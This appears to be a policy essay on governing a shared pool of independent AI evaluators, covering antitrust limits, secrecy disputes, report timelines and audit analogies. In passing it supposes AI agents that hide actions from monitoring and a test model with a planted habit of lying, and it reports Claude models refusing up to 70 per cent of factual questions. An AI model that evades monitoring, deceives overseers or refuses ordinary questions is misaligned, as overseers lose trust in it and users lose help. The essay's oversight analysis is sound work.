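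Someone other than the developer should decide what to redact. Anthropic's arrangement with METR's embedded team goes part of the way. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic may redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly contest the cuts without revealing what they contained. Readers can then learn that the two disagree, but they can't tell who is right.

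The board should rule on what evaluators may see, as it does in other disputes over access, and it can let one cleared person look at the material first. Protecting a trade secret may justify withholding a document from an evaluator who will soon move to a direct rival, but it almost never justifies withholding it from everyone in the pool.

The board is less suited to judging what the public may read, because it would be ruling on its own evaluators' criticism of a developer. A small separate panel could do this better, perhaps made up of a retired judge, an engineer with no current ties to developers, and someone experienced in valuing trade secrets. The developer would have to identify each disputed passage, explain how a rival could use it, and suggest wording that keeps the finding but removes the secret. If the panel agreed that a passage was secret, it could still state publicly whether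 the withheld evidence supported the evaluators' conclusion.

Either side could appeal to a court, which would read the disputed passage in private. The rest of the report should be published in the meantime, because a developer might otherwise contest one paragraph to delay the whole report. The panel could also publish how many of each developer's claims it rejected. This record would make it harder for a company that had lost most of its claims to make another, and would give a company that usually won good evidence that it was not using trade secrets as an excuse to withhold information.

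## Competition law and rivals' influence over the board

Developers that share a board could use it for purposes other than safety. They could agree to release models more slowly, which would save them all money, or press for rules that would cost a rival more than themselves. Competition law restricts agreements to slow releases, but it does much less to prevent one-sided rules, so the board's own procedures would have to prevent those.

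### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds, including limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. If six developers agreed to hold back their next models, a court could well treat that as a limit on output.

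Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a developer that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

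The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause, and that other developers should then pause work on similar models. According to Felstead, the legal risk is small if each company decides for itself but large if they all sign a contract to pause. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove an illegal agreement.

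Paying for evaluators together is much safer under competition law, because it does not limit what anyone develops or sells. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow development with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Partly to address antitrust concerns, Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run their pooled fund. Developers could still break competition law if they used such a fund to agree to hold down evaluators' pay, since that would fix the price of the evaluators' work.

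Whether developers may share test results depends on what the results reveal. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful template for sharing vulnerabilities in AI models, but not for discussing release dates or the pace of development. Developers could probably share a warning that agents can evade monitoring, but not a list of when each developer expects to fix the problem and launch its next model.

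Rivals that share information through an intermediary may still break competition law. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into the same pricing software. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the court found an unlawful agreement plausible partly because the hotels allegedly knew their rivals were also supplying data, and mostly followed the software's recommendations. In 2025 another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. A board's headquarters would know all six developers' release plans, so if it advised them on timing, it could play much the same role as the software allegedly did.

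On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and rival executives publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the lawsuit shows that developers have to worry about private lawsuits as well as government enforcement.

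### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreed delay in training or releasing models could easily fall under this wording. Regulators also do not need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior Commission official's view that an exchange of information can be enough in cases about pricing algorithms.

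Article 101 allows some restrictions that promote technical progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Joint funding of evaluators could plausibly meet these conditions, but a collective delay would be harder to justify, particularly if each developer could reduce the danger by itself.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel cars' exhaust gases better than the law required. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers could similarly share a test, but they should not agree to do no more than pass it.

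### How a statute changes the position

Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if a law required developers to stop work at a given level of danger, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning applies to most of a statutory board's work. The table compares how American law treats a voluntary arrangement and a statutory board.

| Activity | If developers arrange it among themselves | If a statute requires it |
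|---|---|---|
| Paying for evaluators | Usually lawful, unless they also agree on evaluators' pay | Lawful, because the levy is compulsory |
| Sharing a safety flaw | Usually lawful if the details are technical | Lawful; the board can send out the warning |
| Sharing release dates | Risky | Developers can tell the board, but the board should not tell their rivals |
| Delaying a release | Possibly illegal in itself | Lawful if the law or an authorised official orders it; risky if developers agree to a longer delay |

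Developers would lose this protection if they went beyond what the law required. If executives met at the board's offices and privately agreed to wait until spring, the board's existence would not make their agreement legal. The board should therefore publish agendas, keep minutes and have a competition lawyer present whenever rival developers meet.

### The dental examiners case

A board is in a weaker legal position when people from the industry make its decisions. In the leading American case, North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of whom were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and many did.

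American states may restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the state's dental board did not share that immunity. A board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises the board. A state official who does not work in that market must actually review the substance of the board's anticompetitive decisions, not merely have the power to do so, and must be able to veto or change them.

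The dissenting justices complained that the Court had not explained how many market participants amount to control. This would matter for a state AI board like the nine-member one described earlier, because two vacancies among its independent members would put industry in control, and the board could then lose its immunity halfway through the year. The safest course is to give industry members no vote on decisions about a particular developer, and to have a state official review general rules that could exclude competitors.

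Evaluator organisations can be market participants too, and could exclude competitors much as dentists excluded teeth whiteners. For example, if their staff controlled the committee that decides who may join the pool, and the committee required five years' experience of testing frontier models, new organisations would be unable to join and the established ones would get all the work.

The ruling applies directly to state boards. For a federal board, courts would ask whether Congress intended the board's statute to displace antitrust law, so Congress should make its intent clear.

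### Private boards with public powers

A private federal board faces a further constitutional problem under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public agency remains in charge. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the doctrine to FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities. The court found that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let FINRA's own hearing continue.

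In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over those rules. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FTC change the rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*.

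The Supreme Court sent three cases about the authority back to the lower courts in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the law that December, but the Fifth Circuit again found it unconstitutional in June 2026. The Fifth Circuit objected to the private authority's enforcement powers, including subpoenas, searches, suspensions and fines.

An AI board would need similar powers to obtain documents and penalise a developer that refused. Thomas would let the supervising agency enforce the rules alongside his private organisation, because giving the organisation sole power would raise nondelegation problems. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the Fifth Circuit. It would be safer for the private board to choose the evaluators and the agency to order the developer to admit them. The agency would need a short deadline for issuing the order,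 perhaps two working days, or a developer could keep evaluators out while officials reviewed the case.

This weakens the protection from the president that Thomas sought in a private board, because the doctrine requires that final decisions rest with an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss. Thomas notes that some courts also expect the agency to be able to rewrite the organisation's rules. To limit political interference, he would confine such changes to listed subjects and require public comment, written reasons and court review. These limits would help if a president used the agency to rewrite the rules, but would help less if the agency did not sign orders.

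The Cato Institute also argues that people who exercise federal power are federal officers even if they work for a private body, in which case the Constitution would require the president, a department head or a court to appoint them. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument. If the Supreme Court accepted it, Thomas's plan for board members to choose their own successors would probably fail. A public commission would avoid these problems, but the president could still dismiss its members.

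### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the government in September for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations between developers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

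Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. The bill would let companies share information, money, staff and other resources to deal with serious AI security risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay a model without waiting for approval, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

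In court, however, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, which the bill defines as meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. That might be hard to prove, because a delay agreed by every leading developer also relieves each one of competition. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by giving a less careful developer time to catch up.

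Thomas's provisional body would rely on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. A voluntary agreement under that section can take effect only after the Attorney General, having consulted the FTC chairman, finds that it is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably work. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the agreement must normally be public and that meetings are open unless defence or confidentiality requires otherwise. The antitrust protection covers only actions that follow the agreement's terms and do not deliberately violate antitrust law.

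The second Trump administration has used section 708 for munitions and nuclear energy, but no court has ruled in a published decision on how far the protection extends.

Many antitrust specialists would prefer official guidance to any exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of an expert panel opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned collaboration, but getting one often takes months, according to an article in Just Security. Guidance also would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September.

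A short clause in the board's statute could solve most of this. It could protect a developer from antitrust liability when it pays the levy, admits evaluators, supplies information or obeys a lawful order, and leave every other agreement between developers under ordinary antitrust law. A developer that wanted to delay a model would then have to do so alone or persuade a public official to order the delay.

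### Rules that favour one developer

A safety rule can hurt a developer even if its rivals have made no secret agreement. Suppose each new model needs a test that costs its developer $2 million. That is 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion, but 4 per cent for one earning $50 million. A levy based on size would not correct this if developers had to pay for the tests separately. The board should therefore pay for compulsory tests from the levy.

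Thomas and Google both suggest that the threshold for joining the scheme should start with models that took at least 10^26 basic calculations to train, and later be replaced by a measure of what a model can do. In Thomas's scheme, the threshold determines who must obey the rules and who may vote on them. Established companies would therefore have an interest in where it is set, so he would have the supervising agency set it. He also wants the threshold to include start-ups that build new models, so that they have a say, and argues that taking part would cost little compared with such large training runs.

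Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's proposal, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest too, but his objection would also apply to a board whose technical work depended on the largest developers.

Thomas's board would approve rules that technical committees had drafted with help from staff on loan from developers. Suppose four of a committee's seven voting members come from developers that keep their model weights private, and they draft a rule requiring every developer to be able to switch off its model remotely. A company that publishes its weights could not comply, because other people run copies on their own computers. The independent board members might approve the rule without realising that it would ban a rival's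 business model.

A company that publishes its model's weights may still deserve a stricter test. Users can remove safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall the copies if someone finds a danger later. The rule should specify the harm it is meant to prevent and let a developer show that its model is too weak to cause that harm, or that another safeguard would work. Thomas proposes keeping a public register of approved downloadable models and having the first tests done at public expense, which would reduce the cost for small companies. But anyone deploying these models would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards, which might deter some.

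Staff seconded from developers should advise these committees but not vote, and the board should publish who suggested each rule. Before adopting a rule, the board could ask every affected developer to estimate what it would cost them and explain any cheaper way to achieve the same result. Companies would exaggerate their costs, but the board would at least notice a rule that cost one developer twenty times as much as it cost its rivals.

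The timing of an evaluation can matter as much to a developer as the content of the rules. If two developers submit models in the same week and only one team can run a six-week biology test, the developer tested second may launch six weeks late. The board should draw lots to set the order, and borrow specialists if the delay would be long.

Rivalry can also strengthen enforcement if, as Thomas expects, developers want each other scrutinised. A rival's engineers may recognise a misleading safety claim that a board member would miss. The board could let developers propose tests and submit complaints about one another, provided each developer also had to take any test it proposed. This would discourage a developer from demanding a test that its own models would fail. The evaluators would still need to propose their own tests, in case no developer asked for a strict one.

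### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards turned off. They published their results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at keeping to their developer's instructions, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini when users tried to trick them into breaking safety rules. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models gave few false answers because they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

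The exercise shows that competitors can find and publish real faults in each other's models, and can also give a rival credit. But both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave each a reason to be fair. A secondee examining a rival for a board might not face that check. The tests may also have favoured the company that wrote them, since developers use their own tests to find and correct faults in their models.

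Neither company let the other examine unreleased models or work inside its offices. According to a March 2026 Lawfare essay, fear of antitrust scrutiny may have led them to limit the exercise to public models. Fear of losing trade secrets would explain this equally well. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

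A board could use developers' knowledge without sending their staff into rivals' offices. Each developer could give the board its best tests, and the pool's evaluators could run them on all six companies' unreleased models. OpenAI's tests might then reveal a fault in Anthropic's next model without anyone at OpenAI seeing the model.

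## Reporting findings and checking the evaluators' work

Suppose the board's evaluators run a test built by a rival developer at developer A and find that A's agents can hide some of their actions from monitoring. The finding has to reach people who can act on it, and A needs a chance to contest it, for example by showing that the evaluators misread a log. Evaluators at another developer may have run the same test badly and missed the same fault, so the board also has to check its evaluators' work.

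### How the PCAOB reports

The PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection of an audit firm. George Kramer, who worked in its legal office for 12 years, describes the procedure in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The audit firm receives a draft and has 30 days to challenge it, and the PCAOB's board members can then change the text. After they issue the final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review any finding before publication. The SEC can refuse, and its rules make findings hard to overturn. During a review, the PCAOB normally publishes the parts the firm has not challenged.

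Each report has two parts. The first is public and lists audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, along with other breaches of the rules. PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* explains that it also covers possible breaches of the independence rules. The second part criticises the firm's quality controls, meaning how it manages and supervises its audits in general. PCAOB's *Remediation* says this part stays private unless the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published withheld portions of two earlier reports because a firm had missed that deadline.

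An AI board could divide its reports similarly. The public part would cover test results, broken safety promises and any limits the developer placed on the evaluators. Criticism of how the developer manages safety, such as poor training for the staff who monitor its agents, could stay private while the developer fixed the problems.

### From draft to publication

The PCAOB published its reports on the largest firms' 2025 inspections in August 2026. That is too slow for AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would license private verifiers, sets a faster timetable. The developer has 14 days to respond to an assessment, the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion, and the government receives a report within 30 days.

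The table uses the bill's first two intervals and adds time for disputes about secrecy.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team leader signs a draft and sends it to the developer and the board's headquarters at the same time |
| 14 | The developer replies, with evidence, to any statement it thinks is wrong |
| 21 | The evaluators answer each point and finish the report |
| 31 | The separate panel on secrecy claims rules on disputed passages |
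| 38 | Board members receive the full report and may add written comments |
| 45 | The board publishes the public part |

Headquarters needs the first draft so that it can later see what changed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. In the example, if A shows that its agents hid 300 actions rather than 500, the evaluators should correct the number. If A asks them to replace "serious" with "moderate", the evaluators should do so only if A gives them evidence about the harm.

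Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold. For instance, a report on A's monitoring might apply only to the version running on 1 March, and only while A's agents have no access to outside email. Anyone relying on the report in June could then check whether it still applied.

If A still disagrees, it could appeal to a court on the ground that the evaluators ignored evidence or went beyond their powers, but the appeal would not delay the parts A had not challenged. Judges are poorly placed to decide technical questions, such as whether an agent's behaviour was deceptive, so the court could order different evaluators to repeat the test.

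### Who may change a finding

The PCAOB's latest reports show why an AI board's members should not be able to rewrite findings in private. The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is the share of inspected audits in which it lacked enough evidence. The combined share for the four largest firms was 26 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5. Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a combined figure of 14 to 17 per cent for 2025, and that the fall was far too large to be chance.

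The firms may have improved. But Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's new board members, or the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The reports on KPMG and Deloitte are dated 21 May, while Ernst & Young's is dated 22 July, a delay that would fit a challenge by the firm. The PCAOB's chair is a former Ernst & Young partner, and so is the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on such challenges. Neither body has said whether these officials stayed out of the firm's case.

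Kramer admits that he is speculating, and the large improvement at BDO, a smaller firm, counts against favouritism towards the largest firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives BDO's deficiency rate as 10 of 29 audits, down from 18 of 30 the year before. BDO and the largest firms may all have improved, or the PCAOB may have become more lenient with all firms. The law makes the drafts and challenges confidential, so the PCAOB could not easily disprove the suspicion even if it were unfounded.

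An AI board can avoid this by letting its members comment on a finding but not delete it. If members think the evaluators are wrong, they can order a repeat test and publish both results. The board should also publish how many findings changed between the draft and final report, who asked for each change, and which board members withdrew from the case, none of which would reveal a developer's secrets.

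### Candour and the public's right to know

A manager who expects a criticism to stay private can agree with it and start repairs, rather than calling a lawyer as they might if they expected headlines. The PCAOB's 12-month limit also gives the firm a reason to finish the repairs.

Published findings can mislead as well. The PCAOB warns that its inspections are not designed to find every fault and that a report is not a balanced report card. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the American audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, cites a finding that 80 per cent of investors thought performance figures without context were not enough to judge a firm. An AI board would have the same difficulty. Its evaluators would look hardest where they expected trouble, so five findings at one company and two at another would not show that the first was more dangerous.

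But twelve months is a long time to withhold findings about an AI developer. The developer could train and release several models in that time while its agents ran under controls that the board knew were weak. Some of the most important findings also concern management. If executives overruled a safety team to meet a release date, the public should not have to wait a year to find out, or never find out because the company later rewrote its procedures. And if inspectors spend more of their time on management, more of their findings will be private. Accounting Today reports that the PCAOB's new leaders plan to focus inspections on firms' overall quality controls, which could leave investors knowing less.

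A better limit for AI would be 90 days or the release of the developer's next major model, whichever came first. The public report could say at once that the private part contained, for example, two criticisms of how the developer supervised its agents, with repairs due by 1 June. The evaluators would have to test the repairs before the board accepted them, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring.

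The shorter limit would probably make people at the company less candid. The board can reduce this effect by never naming the employees who spoke to its evaluators, but executives will still be more guarded. Broken promises and obstruction should always go in the public part, because a company that can hide them by apologising has little reason to avoid them. Instructions for exploiting a flaw should stay out of the public part for as long as anyone could use them.

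### When there is no time for a draft

Some findings are too urgent for a 45-day wait. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Its list of critical incidents also includes stolen model weights and loss of control over a model. A board could use the same definitions for its urgent reporting route and instruct evaluators to report reasonable suspicions as well as proven cases.

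Any evaluator should be able to report an urgent finding by calling a duty officer at headquarters. The officer would immediately tell the developer's head of security, since the developer can usually shut down a system faster than anyone else. Within 24 hours, the officer would send the evidence to the official with emergency powers. A team leader who disagreed could attach a note but could not delay the report. The developer could send its own account at the same time.

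This would produce false alarms, and some would interrupt expensive training runs. The board should still not punish an evaluator for an honest mistake, because other evaluators would then wait for proof before raising an alarm. It could publish an account of each alarm within 45 days so that outsiders could see whether evaluators were raising too many.

### A lesson from ship inspection

If a developer complains that the board's evaluators are careless, the board cannot be the only judge. European shipping law offers one way to involve an outside judge. Classification societies are private organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Governments authorise some of these societies to inspect ships on the government's behalf, but the societies compete for shipowners' business and so have a reason to be lenient.

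Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) required the authorised societies to set up an independent body by June 2011 to assess and certify their quality systems. The body must assess these systems regularly and recommend improvements to individual societies and to all of them together. It sets its own working methods. It must give the European Commission and the countries where ships are registered full information about its findings, especially where safety may have suffered. The Commission periodically assesses the body itself and reports the results to EU governments.

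This arrangement makes rivals pay attention to one another's standards without inspecting one another. But the body judges the societies against ISO 9001, a general quality management standard that mainly concerns whether an organisation has sound procedures and follows them. A surveyor can follow every procedure and still miss a crack in a hull, so the regulation's preamble also calls for Commission inspectors to have access to the ships and their files.

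A similar body could check whether METR, Apollo and the other organisations that lend evaluators train them properly, keep usable records and protect developers' secrets. It should not depend on those organisations for money or staff, because in such a small field its inspectors would otherwise be judging friends and former colleagues. The separate, publicly funded standards board proposed earlier could do this. It could also inspect the headquarters of the board that runs the pool, including how that board draws lots and handles developers' objections.

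### Repeat tests

The board needs to repeat some of the evaluators' work, because checking their procedures does not show whether their findings are accurate. In Gujarat, for example, an independent agency repeated pollution readings.

Suppose one assessment in five misses a fault that a second team would find. If the board picks an assessment at random and repeats it, there is an 80 per cent chance that the repeat reveals no miss. The chance of six repeats in a row revealing none is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. So the chance of catching at least one miss is

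1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74 per cent.

With twelve repeats it rises to 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 per cent. The table gives the figures for more reliable evaluators.

| Assessments that miss a fault | 6 repeats | 12 repeats | 24 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 74% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 1 in 20 | 26% | 46% | 71% |

A few repeats are therefore enough to detect a pool that often misses faults, but not to show that a pool is good. If all twelve repeats found no missed faults, the board could be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate was no higher than about 22 per cent. It would have to combine several years' results to say much more, and by then many of the evaluators and most of the tests would have changed.

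Twelve repeats a year are affordable. If each took two people six weeks, they would need 144 person-weeks, or about 2.8 evaluators working full time for a year. At the $1.5 million per evaluator in the worked budget, that would cost about $4.2 million, or 6 per cent of the total.

The calculation assumes that the board chooses which assessments to repeat at random and that the first team does not know in advance which ones. The second team must not see the first team's result. The developer also has to preserve the versions of the model and monitoring software that the first team examined, or the second team may find a fault that did not exist before. The board can order extra repeats when a result looks suspicious, but it should count them separately, since they will reveal more misses than a random sample would.

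Random repeats must also follow the trade secret rules. Evaluators between postings could repeat tests that only require questioning a model. To repeat work that involves training methods, the board would need people who were not about to join a rival, and might have to use listed experts.

When two evaluators disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, a third could examine their reasoning before the board records that one of them missed a problem. Repeating an evaluation with a second team cannot reveal a fault that both teams are bad at finding. The board could test for faults that teams tend to miss by planting known ones. With the developer's agreement, it might give a test model a hidden habit of lying about its work and see how many teams notice.

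### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft manufacturers, lets their employees do some certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees check that designs meet the FAA's requirements while being paid by the company.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, traces both crashes to new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Each time, the sensor was faulty and the pilots could not regain control. The committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

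According to AirInsight, the House committee documented several instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on important safety information. Some had raised concerns inside the company. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request. The 737 MAX had passed certification. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said in remarks carried by Good Morning America.

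The day before the first crash, another crew flying the same aircraft encountered the same fault and survived by cutting power to the part that was forcing the nose down. The captain reported some of the warnings he had seen but not how the crew had saved the aircraft, so the next crew did not have that information. An evaluator who works around an odd failure should likewise record both the failure and the workaround.

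Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020, and in 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The pressure on employees seems to have been harder to remove. In a letter, the Senate Commerce Committee cited continuing reports of undue pressure on Boeing staff who did delegated work. It also noted that the FAA had promised measurable criteria for returning more work to Boeing only by September 2025, six months after the agency was due to decide on the delegation programme's future. The FAA renewed the programme for three years from June 2025. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) quotes the agency as seeing improvement "in most areas", including policies against interference.

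The FAA was more careful about final safety certificates for individual aircraft. It had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX and the 787 because of production problems. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026, the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing, citing eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026).

Evaluators in the pool would not work for the developers, so they would face less direct pressure than Boeing's staff. But 36 evaluators cannot run every test at six companies, and the board will be tempted to let developers run most of them and have its evaluators sign the results. If it does, it should copy the alternating weeks, with its own evaluators running the test for one model and the developer running it for the next. Before handing over any test, it should also publish which results would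 make it take the test back.

The warning signs from Boeing are easy to recognise in an AI company. They include employees whose internal concerns never reach the evaluators, people doing delegated tests who complain of pressure, and managers at headquarters who overrule specialists after a call from the developer. Headquarters should log every decision to overrule a specialist, with the reasons, and let the specialist appeal directly to the board members.

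### Britain's Building Safety Regulator

A board can also be independent but too slow. Britain created its Building Safety Regulator after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. According to the House of Lords' *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), a debate on a committee's report, the old rules had often let the construction industry choose its regulator, which gave regulators a commercial incentive not to be too strict. The new regulator took away that choice for high-rise residential buildings, much as an AI board would take it away from developers.

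The law gave the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. Many applicants waited up to a year, which delayed new homes and left people living behind dangerous cladding. In August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, according to Housing Today (2026).

One cause was the way the regulator assembled its teams. Each application needed several kinds of specialist, such as a building inspector, a fire expert and a structural engineer. These specialists were already scarce, and the regulator initially borrowed them from other organisations for each case. A team has to wait for its last member. If it needs six specialists and each has a 90 per cent chance of being available on time, there is only a 53 per cent chance that all six will be.

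Applicants caused some of the delay. The regulator had not explained clearly what it wanted, but some applicants could not show how their building would avoid collapse, and others' own computer models showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits.

In August 2025 the regulator set up an "innovation unit" to replace the borrowed teams for new buildings. The government changed the regulator's leadership, paid for more staff and, on 27 January 2026, made the regulator a separate statutory body, as Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) records. The regulator issued clearer guidance and planned to let construction begin before applicants had settled details that did not affect safety. The table compares the legal targets with median times for April to June and for the 12 weeks to 1 November, taken from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application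 data* (2026).

| Type of work | Target | April–June 2026 | To 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New high-rise buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal works | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |

The reforms more than halved the wait for new buildings, but all three medians were still well above the legal limit. The regulator's approval rate for new-building applications also rose, from 39 per cent in August 2025 to 95 per cent. Either better applications or a more lenient regulator could explain the rise, and only reviewing some of the approved plans again could show which it was.

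An AI board with permanent teams would avoid much of this trouble. It could still have the same problem when it uses listed experts or repeats tests, because it would need to bring several busy people together for a few weeks. It should also avoid counting part-time specialists as full posts. In June, the regulator's integrated teams included 36 building inspectors, equivalent to only 23.9 full-time inspectors.

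Demand can also rise suddenly. Builders submitted 17 applications for high-rise buildings in July 2026, then 64 in September to apply before a new levy took effect, and six in October. AI developers might similarly rush to submit models before a stricter test took effect. The board could prevent this by applying the new test to any model released after a set date, regardless of when the developer submitted it.

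### What a legislature could ask for each year

The Building Safety Regulator publishes far more about its performance than most public bodies, but its figures need careful reading. In May 2026 its chair said approvals typically took 13 to 15 weeks, according to Urban Living News' *Gateway 2 approvals move closer to 12-week target, says BSR*, while the official median for that quarter was 22 weeks. The regulator also leaves invalid and withdrawn applications out of its approval rates. From April to June, 299 applications for internal works were invalid or withdrawn, more than the 237 it decided.

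Waiting times that count only finished cases have a further flaw. They rise when a regulator clears its oldest cases and fall when it ignores them. A statute for an AI board should therefore define each measure, and have someone outside the board check the figures. A legislature could ask for these:

1. **Vacancies.** The share of evaluator posts and board seats that were empty, and for how long, with part-time staff counted by the hours they worked.
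2. **Waiting times.** The median and longest times from an order to an evaluator's first full access, and from draft to publication, including cases still open.
3. **Objections.** The number each developer made and the number the board upheld, by ground.
4. **Changed findings.** How many findings changed after the first draft, who asked, and how many private criticisms passed their deadline.
5. **Repeat tests.** How many the board drew at random, how many revealed a miss, and how serious the missed faults were.
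6. **Moves to developers.** How many evaluators and headquarters staff left for a developer, and whether they had examined it.
7. **Pressure.** How often managers overruled evaluators, and how many evaluators or developers' employees complained of interference.

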